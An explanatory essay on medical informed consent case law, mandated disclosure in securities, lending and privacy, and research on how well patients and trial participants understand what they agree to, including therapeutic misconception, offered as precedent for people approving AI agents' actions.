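# Informed consent and mandated disclosure as precedents for asking non-experts to approve AI decisions

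## What does the law require when a layperson must approve an expert's decision?

Informed consent is permission that a capable person gives voluntarily after learning, and ideally understanding, what matters to the decision. Doctors need it before operating, and researchers need it before enrolling anyone in a trial. Mandated disclosure is a legal rule that one party must give the other specified information before a decision. Lenders, websites and companies that sell shares must all follow such rules. Both rest on the assumption that someone who knows much less than the expert can still make the decision if the expert first gives them the right information.

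The D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) is a leading American decision on what a doctor must tell a patient. Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, entered a Washington hospital in February 1959 with severe pain between his shoulder blades. His neurosurgeon, William Spence, told him he needed a laminectomy, the removal of part of a vertebra, for a suspected ruptured disc. Canterbury did not object or ask what the operation involved, and Spence did not mention that roughly one laminectomy in a hundred leads to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". She signed a consent form at the hospital after the surgery. The next day Canterbury fell from his bed, and within hours he had lost the use of his lower body. He sued, and nine years after the operation he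 still needed crutches.

People who use an AI agent, an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, face a smaller version of the same request. Suppose an agent is repairing a shop's website and asks the owner to approve a command that will alter the customer database. She does not understand the command. She can approve it, refuse it, or ask for an explanation that she cannot check.

The principal is the person for whom another acts and whose approval the other seeks, such as Canterbury in the hospital or the shop owner at her screen. AI researchers distinguish two aims for a system that acts for someone. Intent alignment means that the system tries to do what its principal wants. Value alignment means that it acts on the right values, or on its principal's deeper values, whether or not anyone instructed it to. Consultation matters most for intent alignment, because the system will often be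 unsure what its principal wants, and its designers expect it to ask. The answer is then its best evidence of the principal's wishes, but a "yes" from someone who did not understand the question is weak evidence. A value-aligned system could in principle act well without asking, so the quality of the reply matters less.

### The elements and purposes of consent

Writers on research ethics usually break informed consent into five elements. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, define them roughly as follows:

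- Capacity is the ability to make the decision, which depends on being able to understand the information.
- Voluntariness means that nobody coerces or persuades the person.
- Disclosure means that the person receives all the relevant information, including the purpose of the study, its risks, its possible benefits and the alternatives.
- Understanding means that the person comprehends the information and sees how it bears on his or her own situation.
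- Decision is the choice itself, to take part or not.

Nobody pressured Canterbury, and he did make a decision of a sort. His legal capacity was doubtful because he was under twenty-one, then the age of majority. But disclosure was clearly missing, and without it he could not understand the risk. Read literally, the ban on persuasion is stricter than ordinary medical practice. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, allows a doctor to recommend a treatment but not to pressure the patient into accepting it.

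Tam and colleagues say that consent in research serves to respect and promote participants' autonomy and to protect them from harm. Doctors and judges appeal to both purposes in ordinary treatment too. The two can conflict, as they did in the UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with insulin-dependent diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have babies with broad shoulders, and she had a 9 to 10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders get stuck. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, knew this but did not tell her. McLellan thought serious injury to the baby was very unlikely. Even when the shoulders get stuck, the risk of nerve damage to the arm is about 0.2 per cent, and the risk that a trapped cord starves the baby of oxygen is below 0.1 per cent.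 She also believed that any diabetic woman told of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, and that caesareans were not in mothers' interests. During the birth, Montgomery's son was stuck for twelve minutes, and he has cerebral palsy.

McLellan stayed silent because she thought she was sparing women needless surgery. Her silence was at least arguably justified if consent exists to protect patients from harm, but it was wrong in itself if consent exists to respect their choices. All seven judges held that she should have spoken.

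However, negligence law protects autonomy only indirectly. Under *Canterbury*, a patient has a claim only if the undisclosed risk materialises and injures them, however unpardonable the omission. The patient must also show that disclosure would have changed the decision. The D.C. Circuit judged this by what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done, because it distrusted testimony coloured by "hindsight and bitterness". So a doctor who hides a serious risk that never materialises is not liable in negligence, even though the patient was no better informed than the plaintiff in *Canterbury*.

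### From permission to information

Histories of informed consent usually begin with the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff agreed to an examination under ether and, by her account, told the doctors that there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, the surgeons removed a fibroid tumour. She then developed gangrene and lost several fingers. The doctors disputed her account, but the appeal judges had to accept it as true because the trial judge had directed a verdict against her. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that any mentally competent adult may decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and Cardozo held that it was not liable for the wrongs of the surgeons, who were independent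 professionals.

*The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025) describes Cardozo's sentence as a later touchstone for informed consent, and notes that scholars have questioned the use of the case as a byword for self-determination. Their doubt is reasonable, because Schloendorff complained that surgeons had overridden her refusal, and the decision did not depend on how well anyone had explained the tumour to her. According to the LSU Law Center's *Defining Consent*, consent historically meant only getting the patient's permission before treatment.

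The requirement that people understand what they consent to appeared in research before it took hold in ordinary treatment. In 1947 the American judges who tried German doctors at Nuremberg for experiments on prisoners set out ten principles for experiments on human beings, known as the Nuremberg Code. Under the first principle, voluntary consent is essential, and the subject should know and understand enough to make an enlightened decision. Tam and colleagues trace research consent to the Code and to the Declaration of Helsinki (1964), the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics. Later research regulation, including the principles of the American Belmont Report (1979), developed the same requirement.

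Ten years after the Code, the phrase "informed consent" entered American malpractice law through the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo, aged 55, had poor circulation in his legs. Doctors at Stanford injected a contrast fluid into his aorta to find the blockage on an X-ray, and he woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. His surgeon had told him that his condition was serious but had not explained all the possibilities of the procedures. The appeal judges set aside his award of $213,355 because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury to infer negligence from the events themselves, an error unrelated to what the surgeon had disclosed.

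The lasting part of the opinion concerned disclosure. *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* credits it with introducing the term "informed consent". Professor Katz, quoted in the LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent*, reads it as apparently the first recognition that a doctor might be liable for withholding important information beyond the nature of the procedure. This extended the doctor's duty from getting permission to giving information. Schloendorff's surgeons did something she had forbidden, whereas Salgo had agreed to the injection but knew little about what it might do to him.

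### Whose judgment sets the standard

Once doctors owe patients information, courts must decide how much. Before 1972, most American courts required a doctor to disclose what doctors in the community customarily disclosed, and the patient needed an expert witness to prove the custom. British courts used a similar standard, the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what he or she did. The House of Lords applied that test to warnings, with some qualifications, in *Sidaway* (1985). The Scottish courts followed this approach and rejected Montgomery's claim because the health board's experts thought it acceptable not to mention shoulder dystocia.

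The court in *Canterbury* gave several reasons for abandoning professional custom. It doubted that any real custom existed, and suspected that a medical witness who described one would merely be giving a personal opinion. It also worried that a habit of saying nothing could be mistaken for a considered practice. More fundamentally, the choice belongs to the patient, and a doctor who decides what the patient is told takes control of that choice. Spence had testified that mentioning the risk of paralysis was not good practice because it might deter patients from surgery they needed. The court held that doctors could not stay silent merely to prevent a refusal. They could withhold information when disclosure would itself threaten the patient's well-being, and could proceed without consent in an emergency.

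The court replaced custom with materiality as the test for what doctors must disclose. A risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably give it weight in deciding whether to go ahead. The doctor must also disclose the alternatives and the likely result of no treatment. The court declined to require disclosure of whatever the individual patient would have thought important, because doctors would have to guess what that was.

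In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), a patient who was already blind in one eye had an operation that carried a risk of blindness in the other, a risk that mattered more to her than it would to most people. The High Court of Australia therefore added a second limb to the test of materiality, under which a risk is also material if the doctor is or should be aware that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. The UK Supreme Court adopted both limbs in *Montgomery* and dropped the *Bolam* test for advice about risks. American states remain divided between the professional standard and the patient standard.

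Neither version of materiality sets a numerical threshold. Among the earlier American decisions cited by the D.C. Circuit, one required disclosure of a 1 per cent chance of hearing loss, while another cleared a doctor who had not mentioned a 1.5 per cent chance of losing an eye. The judges in *Montgomery* said that percentages cannot settle whether a risk is material, because its significance also depends on the nature of the harm, what the patient hopes to gain and what alternatives are available. They conceded that this would make lawsuits less predictable, but found that acceptable. They answered the complaint that consultations are too short by saying that a legal duty is needed precisely so that hurried doctors stop and talk. They also suggested that patients who accept responsibility for a choice may sue less often, but cited no evidence.

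If experts have to explain risks only when asked about them specifically, the people who know least get the least protection. Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The Scottish trial judge held that this did not oblige McLellan to explain the dangers, because Montgomery had not asked about specific risks. The D.C. Circuit had already rejected that kind of reasoning in 1972, because patients may be confused, overawed or ashamed to ask, and few could identify the right questions without some explanation first.

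### What courts test, and what they leave out

The materiality standard changed what doctors have to say, but it did not make a patient's understanding the test of whether they had done their duty. In a footnote to *Canterbury* the judges warned that the label "informed consent" could mislead, because it implies that the degree of the patient's comprehension is decisive. A doctor discharges the duty by making a reasonable effort to convey sufficient information, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor, does not fully grasp it. In another footnote they dismissed the worry that laypeople cannot follow medical explanations. The judges thought that only an exceptional patient would fail to understand a plain account "at least in a rough way", but they offered no measurements to support this empirical claim.

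The UK judges in *Montgomery* went further. They wanted doctors to have a dialogue with the patient, aimed at helping her understand her condition, the treatment and the reasonable alternatives. A doctor does not meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely demanding a signature. Still, the duty is to take reasonable care that the patient is aware of material risks, so a court examines how the doctor explained them, and a patient who misunderstood a careful explanation would probably lose.

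Koch (2024), in *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension*, argues that American law should close this gap by making comprehension part of an informed consent claim. A court could ask either whether the patient understood the risks, benefits and alternatives, or whether the doctor made sure that the patient did. She prefers the first test, partly because the second could slide back into a test of disclosure. Her main argument is that a choice made without understanding is not real self-determination. She also expects the change to narrow disparities in care, because the present rule does least for patients with limited health literacy or good reason to distrust doctors. She adds, as a smaller point, that doctors who fear lawsuits disclose too much, which can overwhelm the patient.

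A court can reconstruct, at least roughly, what a doctor said, but it has much less evidence of what a patient understood years earlier, and the patient's later injury gives them a strong reason to remember being confused. Koch concedes that comprehension is hard to measure reliably and hopes that research will supply workable standards. The disclosure test is more practical because doctors can know in advance whether they have complied, but a consent can satisfy the law even when the patient has little idea what they agreed to.

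### The same model in finance, credit and privacy

Legislators outside medicine adopted much the same rule: the better-informed party must disclose, and the other party's choice then stands. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) treat patient consent, borrower protection, consumer protection and contract formation as uses of this one technique, which they consider the most common way to protect personal autonomy in modern society.

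The US Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the 1929 crash, requires a company that offers securities to the public to file a registration statement and, generally, to give investors a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Some American states let officials block offerings they thought unfair. Congress chose disclosure instead, so a bad investment may lawfully be sold if the company describes it accurately. Securities law also has a test of materiality. In a 1976 case about shareholder votes, the US Supreme Court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider important.

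The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 addressed the narrower problem that lenders quoted the price of credit in ways borrowers could not compare. For example, a lender might charge 6 per cent interest on the full sum of a $1,000 loan that the borrower repays in twelve equal monthly instalments. The interest comes to $60, so "6 per cent" sounds right. But the borrower repays part of the principal every month and on average owes far less than $1,000, so the true annual rate is about 10.9 per cent. The Act requires lenders to state the total finance charge and an annual percentage rate calculated by a common method. It originally did almost nothing to limit the price itself.

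Online privacy notices extend the model to transactions that people enter many times a day. A 2003 California law requires commercial websites that collect personal information from the state's residents to post a privacy policy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, requires organisations to tell people why they collect personal data and how long they will keep it. If an organisation relies on consent, the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

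Disclosure under these statutes is less personal than informed consent in medicine. A doctor under *Montgomery* must fit the explanation to the patient, notice her worries and put the facts in terms she can follow, whereas a prospectus, loan form or privacy notice gives everyone the same words, usually without a conversation. The D.C. Circuit based the doctor's duty partly on the patient's trust, which it said creates obligations beyond those of parties dealing at arm's length. Lenders and websites usually deal with people at arm's length. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that mandated disclosure, including informed consent in medicine, fails both to inform people and to improve their decisions.

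## Do patients and research participants understand what they sign?

The judges in *Canterbury* assumed that almost any patient would roughly follow a plain explanation. Researchers have since tested that assumption, mostly in clinical trials. Tam and colleagues combined 103 such studies published up to October 2013, covering 135 groups of participants. A third of the groups came from cancer trials. Most groups were adult patients, but 34 were parents or guardians deciding for a child. The review left out studies that tried to improve understanding, so its results describe what ordinary consent procedures achieve.

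| What participants had to know | Pooled share who knew it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They may withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
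| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
| Other treatment is available if they withdraw | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| The study compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| Success is uncertain (no therapeutic misconception) | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| The name of at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

Randomisation means that chance decides which treatment each participant gets, and a placebo is an inactive treatment that some receive for comparison. People find these two ideas the hardest to understand, perhaps because neither has a counterpart in ordinary care. Therapeutic misconception usually means a participant's mistaken belief that researchers chose the study's procedures for his or her own medical benefit. Tam and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean not realising that success is uncertain.

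Each figure covers a single item, but a sound decision may depend on several. If 521 of 1,000 trial participants understand randomisation and 670 understand the risks, the two groups add up to 1,191, so at least 191 people (19.1 per cent) and at most 521 (52.1 per cent) understand both. The share would be about 35 per cent if the two kinds of knowledge were unrelated. This range is only illustrative, because the two pooled figures come from different cohorts. If understanding of placebo is included, at 53.3 per cent, the figures are consistent with nobody understanding all three.

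Less educated participants were less likely to understand randomisation, placebo, the nature of the study and their freedom to withdraw, though education did not make a difference on every topic. Critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk. People in phase I trials, which test a drug's safety and dose in small groups, knew more about the risks but less about the purpose of the study.

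Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in any component over thirty years, or over roughly the last twenty, after the World Health Organization had issued guidelines for good clinical practice in trials. They suggest that understanding may have reached its ceiling, that trials have become more complicated, that investigators have not tried hard enough, or that the analysis lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement. The last possibility is serious because the confidence intervals are wide and the early and late studies involved different diseases, countries and questions. The analysis may therefore have missed a modest improvement, though it is evidence against a dramatic one.

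Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a narrower set of studies. They included only studies that used a questionnaire to test people on the content of the consent, excluding interviews and surveys that only asked whether people felt informed. Of the 4,263 articles they retrieved, 14 qualified. They concluded that only a small minority of patients understood placebo, randomisation and risks. In one set of Argentine trials, 10 per cent of participants understood randomisation, and in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 7 per cent understood the side effects.

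They suggest that interviews may have distorted the earlier review by Tam and colleagues, since an interviewer who also worked on the trial could influence the answers. This probably explains little of the difference, because twelve of their fourteen studies also appear in that review. It matters more that they did not pool the results, so the very low scores stand out instead of being averaged with the rest. "A small minority" is also too strong for the results they list. The share of participants who answered correctly about randomisation ranged from 10 to 96 per cent, and in most of the studies it was about half or more.

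### Felt and measured understanding

In the Argentine study, Bertoli and colleagues asked 105 participants in rheumatology trials to rate their own knowledge, and also tested them. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report that 51.4 per cent rated their knowledge as high, but only 14.3 per cent scored high on the test, while 58.1 per cent had an intermediate score and 27.6 per cent a low one. Most participants remembered reading the whole form. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers decided what counted as a high score and the patients may have had a lower standard in mind. Still, a patient's statement that they understand is weak evidence that they do.

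People who agree to join a trial may be more confident that they understand it than people who decline. Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar (2025), in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, surveyed 80 men invited by a Swedish hospital to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80 per cent understood randomisation, but only 12 per cent answered correctly about the trial's additional risks and discomforts. Men who had joined rated their own understanding higher than men who had declined, significantly so on four topics. On the knowledge test, the two groups differed significantly on only three of twenty items, and on one of these, more of the men who had declined knew that nobody had proven either treatment superior. The researchers suggest that feeling well informed may have led some men to join, or that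 men who had joined overestimated their understanding. They could not tell which from 80 respondents and a single questionnaire after the decision.

Comprehension scores are sometimes high. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults an online description of a minor diagnostic procedure, and on average they answered 6.81 of 8 questions correctly. But they were mostly university-educated volunteers, reading about a procedure they were not going to have. Even in this group, the correlation between how well people thought they understood and how well they scored was only 0.35. Some people sincerely overestimate how much they understand. *Enhancing informed consent through multimedia tools in pediatric spinal surgery* (2024) adds that others want to appear competent or are reluctant to admit confusion.

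### What the tests measure

Most of these tests measure what people remember. In the studies Tam and colleagues reviewed, researchers questioned some participants immediately and others years later. The later they asked, the fewer participants could name a risk or explain confidentiality. Someone who weighed a risk carefully and then forgot it would fail such a test, even though their original decision was well informed.

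Tests can also overstate understanding. *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* (2023) quotes a trial patient who knew that a computer would select his treatment at random, but then explained that staff would enter his condition and the computer would work out which treatment was more appropriate. He would probably have answered a yes-or-no question about random selection correctly. Tam and colleagues found that open questions, which people answer in their own words, produced lower scores on several items, including the study's purpose and the freedom to withdraw.

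Scoring rules can also change the result. In their Swedish study, Brandberg and colleagues used the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire and gave no marks for "unsure". Fons-Martinez, Murciano-Gamborino and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults*, adapted the same questionnaire for 1,757 people in Spain, Britain and Romania who read about mock vaccine trials. Their versions for adults and pregnant women kept the original scoring, which gives half marks for "don't know". A person who was unsure about everything would score 0 under the first rule and 50 out of 100 under the second. Participants could also keep the information open in another browser tab while they answered, so the average scores, which were between 82 and 85, reflect whether people can find an answer more than what they would remember when making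 a decision.

Participants who answer a comprehension question wrongly may have been given a poor explanation or none at all. Tiruneh, Yilma and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*, questioned 338 Ethiopian parents whose families had taken part in surveys of child nutrition. Only 26.3 per cent knew that the survey had been research, while more than half thought it was part of a health service. Only 27 per cent knew that they could withdraw freely. However, 69 per cent said that they had received no information about risks, and 47 per cent said the same about withdrawal. The parents were a convenience sample, and some may have forgotten what they were told. If their accounts are right, much of the failure occurred because researchers did not give them the information, which a comprehension test alone would not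 have shown.

There is much less evidence about ordinary treatment, although that is where most people give medical consent. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that understanding is even worse there, because doctors usually explain trials more carefully. That is plausible, but ordinary patients also have less to understand, since they don't have to grasp placebo or randomisation.

Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, studied routine consultations before anaesthesia at a hospital in Leipzig. Afterwards they asked patients to write down the type of anaesthetic, at least one risk they had heard about, and any alternatives the doctor had discussed. Of the 366 patients whose answers they could classify, 197 (54 per cent) got at least one of the three wrong. These patients were older on average and less likely to have a degree, but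 their consultations had lasted about as long as the other patients'.

The anaesthetists believed that the patient had understood in 95.3 per cent of the cases where all the answers were right and in 94.4 per cent of the cases where at least one was wrong, so they could not tell the two groups apart. The study covered one clinic and set a demanding pass mark, so the 54 per cent may not apply elsewhere. But neither the patient's confidence nor the doctor's impression seems to be a good substitute for checking what the patient has understood.

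### Does valid consent require comprehension?

If valid consent requires understanding, much medical research has gone ahead without valid consent. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) use the term "standard view" for the requirement that participants understand everything researchers must disclose. They find this view in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report. They also cite a 2001 survey of American cancer-trial participants, in which 29 per cent wrongly believed that the treatment under study was already proven to be the best for their cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure.

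Few people who hold the standard view treat those consents as invalid. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel of experts who agreed on the facts people must understand before they give samples to a biobank, a store of biological material for research. The experts then learned that a third of potential participants still missed some of those facts after a second explanation and another test. For several of the facts, more than 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who did not understand them.

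Koch would keep the demanding standard and enforce it by adding comprehension to the legal test for medical treatment. She argues from self-determination, and also points out that doctors are more likely to question a patient's mental capacity when the patient rejects their advice. If the doctor knows that the patient understood the options, a refusal is more likely to reflect the patient's values than confusion, and the doctor has better reason to respect it. But it is hard to decide how much understanding is enough. If courts required correct answers to the three Leipzig questions, more than half of those patients would fail, and their anaesthetists would not have known which ones. Doctors would therefore need an explicit test with a pass mark.

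Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, rejects the comprehension standard itself, as he had in a 2003 article in *The Lancet*. He thinks it mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum requirement, puts the whole responsibility for understanding on the investigators, and would force many otherwise ethical studies to stop. According to Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, his positive argument covers only trials beyond phase I that have passed ethical review and whose direct benefits to the participant outweigh the risks. The argument is that understanding matters because it lets people protect their interests. If an independent committee has already found that a trial is in the patient's medical interests, Sreenivasan argues, those interests are safe even when the patient misjudges the risks and benefits.

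Bromwich replies that hardly any trials qualify. Even a trial of two standard treatments usually needs extra blood tests, scans or biopsies, which add risk without benefiting the patient. She also rejects Sreenivasan's suggestion that consent given in ignorance should be treated the same way as refusal in ignorance. A patient who refuses in ignorance may lose a benefit, but one who agrees in ignorance lets someone do something to her body that would otherwise violate her rights. This objection seems right if the purpose of consent is to respect autonomy. But Sreenivasan's argument relies on its other purpose, protecting patients from harm, and a committee can do some of that without the patient's help.

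Misunderstanding may also affect what people agree to. In *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* (2022), people read a consent form for a hypothetical trial. Among those who got both questions about the trial wrong, 94 per cent were willing to enrol a family member, compared with 65 per cent of those who got both right. This does not prove that confusion made them willing, since careless readers may also be more likely to agree. In the Swedish prostate study, however, men who joined knew roughly as much as men who declined.

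Millum and Bromwich keep a strict duty to disclose but require much less understanding. They compare two researchers who each tell a participant about risks A and B of a drug and warn that there may be others. The first knows of no others, but the second knows about risk C and hides it. Both participants understand the same facts, yet only the consent given to the second researcher seems invalid. Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure serves mainly to stop the researcher from controlling the decision by withholding information. In their view, a person consenting needs to understand only that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the proposed act is. A patient who mishears a request to draw blood as a question about the traffic has not consented, but one who understands the request and forgets a risk of the needle may have.

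They still object to bad explanations, and say that researchers who keep using methods known to fail, when better ones are available, may be exercising the same illegitimate control as those who withhold facts. In practice, they and Koch would both press doctors and researchers to explain things better, and they differ mainly over a willing person who still does not understand after a good explanation. Some participants would not meet even their minimal standard. In Tam and colleagues' pooled figures, about a quarter did not understand that taking part was voluntary, and people who think they have no choice arguably do not know they are being asked for consent.

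## Why do research participants mistake a study for treatment?

A participant may know that a trial assigns treatments at random and still expect the researchers to pick the right one for her. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz noticed this while interviewing people in psychiatric studies, and named it therapeutic misconception in 1982. Appelbaum, a psychiatrist, described one of the interviews in a 2021 lecture, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*.

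The participant was a 25-year-old, college-educated woman in a study comparing two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She knew that the purpose was to find out which treatment worked best. Without prompting, she described the three groups, including the placebo group, and said that assignment would be random and double blind, which means that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting what. The interviewer then asked how her own medication would be selected. She said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance". She thought each person would probably receive the medication they needed. When the interviewer asked what "random" meant, she correctly compared it to a lottery, where one patient gets one thing and the next patient gets the next thing. She then wondered aloud whether this study worked that way, and decided that it did not.

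Her mistake came out only when the interviewer asked about her own treatment, so a questionnaire would probably have missed it. In *The therapeutic misconception*, Lidz and Appelbaum (2002) say people make this kind of mistake because they don't appreciate how the imperatives of research differ from those of ordinary treatment.

### Why the mistake comes easily

A doctor treating a patient can raise the dose, add a second drug or switch to something else, but a researcher running a trial often can't, because the results would be hard to interpret. Random assignment stops researchers from steering healthier patients into one group, and blinding keeps expectations from biasing the results. Limits on doses and additional medicines make it clearer which treatment caused an improvement. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) points out that some of these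 procedures might be unethical in routine care, because they restrict how far a doctor can tailor treatment and may expose patients to unnecessary harm.

Patients usually encounter these procedures in a hospital, as part of getting help for an illness. Christopher and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that patients interpret what they hear about a trial in terms of their own illness and needs, so the trial looks like an extension of their treatment.

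Researchers can reinforce this impression without lying. Appelbaum thinks deliberate deception is rare, but notes that investigators avoid the word "experiment" and give trials acronyms such as BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL. *Therapeutic misconceptions* (2025), an article about surgical patients, adds that the mistake is more likely when the investigator seeking consent is also the patient's doctor. The patient then has good reason to assume that her doctor is still treating her.

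### Misconception, misestimation and hope

Many participants expect a trial to help them, but that expectation can have different causes. *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (Horng and Grady, 2003) separates these causes using three invented patients with advanced colon cancer. All three volunteer for the same phase I trial, designed to find the highest dose of a new drug that people can tolerate. The investigator puts the chance of benefit at 5 per cent.

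- Mark, a retired engineer, believes that the trial will measure how well the drug shrinks his tumour, and that the research doctors have his best interests in mind. He puts his chance of benefit at 30 per cent or more. He has a therapeutic misconception.
- Susan, a journalist, knows that the trial is looking for the highest safe dose. She realises that her own dose could be too low to work or high enough to make her very ill. But she calls the trial low-risk and also puts her chance of benefit at around 30 per cent. Horng and Grady call this therapeutic misestimation.
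- Thomas, a painter, understands the purpose and gives roughly the same odds as the investigator. He hopes to be "one of the 5%". This is therapeutic optimism.

Mark also overestimates the benefit, so the conditions can occur together. Horng and Grady consider his misconception the most serious, because he is agreeing to something other than what the researchers propose. Even Millum and Bromwich's minimal standard for consent requires a person to know what the proposed act is, and Mark arguably does not.

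Still, Horng and Grady would sometimes accept consent from a person with a misconception if the researchers have tried and failed to correct it. In a late-stage trial that compares a new drug with the standard one, patients may get almost the same care as they would outside the trial, so the mistake does little harm. But in a phase I trial, Mark expects the doctor to adjust his dose for his benefit, and the trial's design may not allow it.

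In their view, misestimation undermines consent only if the error is large or concerns something especially important to the person. Their example is a cellist who thinks a treatment carries a 10 per cent risk of hearing loss when the real figure is 90 per cent. They suggest that Susan's error might be too small to undermine her consent. That seems generous, since she expects six times the true chance of benefit, and for someone with advanced cancer the chance of benefit may well be the main reason to join.

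They regard optimism as always acceptable, because people can hope for a good result without believing anything false. Lynn Jansen, a bioethicist, replies that the term covers two kinds of optimism, one harmless and the other potentially worrying. Thomas's hope is harmless, but if he accepted that 5 per cent of patients benefit and still felt sure, for no reason, that his own chance was much better, he would be misjudging his prospects despite knowing the statistics. *Therapeutic Misperceptions in Early-Phase Cancer Trials* proposes replacing the separate categories with a continuum. This probably describes real patients better, but makes it harder to say how many have a misconception.

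### How common is it?

The early figures came from psychiatric research. *False hopes and best data* (Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, 1987) reported on 88 participants. According to Psychiatric News, 60 per cent were unaware that assignment was random and 44 per cent did not realise that they might get a placebo. These people lacked facts about the design. Two other beliefs were closer to the misconception itself. Forty per cent expected the researchers to assign treatments according to patients' needs, and 50 per cent thought their doses would be adjusted in the same way.

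Because some researchers said such confusion was to be expected from psychiatric patients, Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso (2004), in *Therapeutic misconception in clinical research*, looked at a much wider range of conditions. *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception* (Grisso, 2002) describes how the team interviewed 225 people who had volunteered for 44 studies at two American medical centres. The studies covered conditions including cancer, depression, heart disease and asthma. Most interviews took place on the day the person consented, and none more than about a week later, so forgetting can't explain many of the errors. The interviewers began with open questions, such as why the person had signed up, and some participants' answers showed that they did not know their "treatment" was part of a research project.

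Raters then read each whole interview for evidence that the participant believed their own needs would lead to adjustments the study's design did not allow, or expected a medical benefit that was impossible or inconsistent with the design. Psychiatric News reports that the team found the misconception in trials for a wide range of conditions. *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (Dunn, Palmer and colleagues, 2006) lists older age, less education and worse self-described health as risk factors from earlier work.

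One weakness is that nobody had recorded what the participants heard when they were recruited, so the team used the consent forms as the standard. Grisso notes that forms, protocols and spoken explanations often disagreed. Some participants may have been accurately repeating what a recruiter told them.

Long interviews are expensive, and raters have to interpret them. Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012), in *Therapeutic Misconception in Research Subjects*, developed a ten-item scale and tested it on 220 trial participants at four medical centres. Psychiatric News gives these results, apparently based on 200 of them:

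| What counted as a misconception | Example of a statement on the scale | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Individualisation | The study gives each person the type and amount of treatment that fits their needs | 24.5% |
| Benefit | A researcher's most important task is to make sure the research helps participants | 35% |
| Purpose | The study exists to give each participant the best possible treatment | 15% |
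| At least one of these | | 50.5% |

So the share of people in this sample with a therapeutic misconception could be 15 per cent or 50.5 per cent, depending on the definition. Agreeing with the benefit statement also doesn't seem to prove that someone has the misconception. They might agree that helping participants is a researcher's most important task because they think it should be, while knowing that the trial has a different aim.

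Estimates from different studies vary for the same reason. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, define the misconception as not understanding that research exists to produce generalisable knowledge, whatever other goals it may have, and deliberately exclude overestimating the benefit. Under their definition Mark has the misconception and Susan does not, but a rater using Grisso's criteria might count both. Wazaify, Khalil and Silverman (2009), in *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians*, looked for the misconception under two definitions when they interviewed outpatients in Cairo. Tam and colleagues' pooled figure is based on an even looser definition.

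### Do the questions create the errors?

*Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?* suggests that participants may misunderstand the question rather than the trial. If a researcher asks a seriously ill man about the purpose of a study, he may say that it is to help him get better, because that is why he joined. The researcher then records him as confused about the science, although he was describing his motive. The paper reports a test of this idea in which lay people online, who were not patients in the study, read a story about a phase I study of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. If they gave the same "wrong" answers, the wording of the question would be a likelier cause than a patient's need to believe in the treatment.

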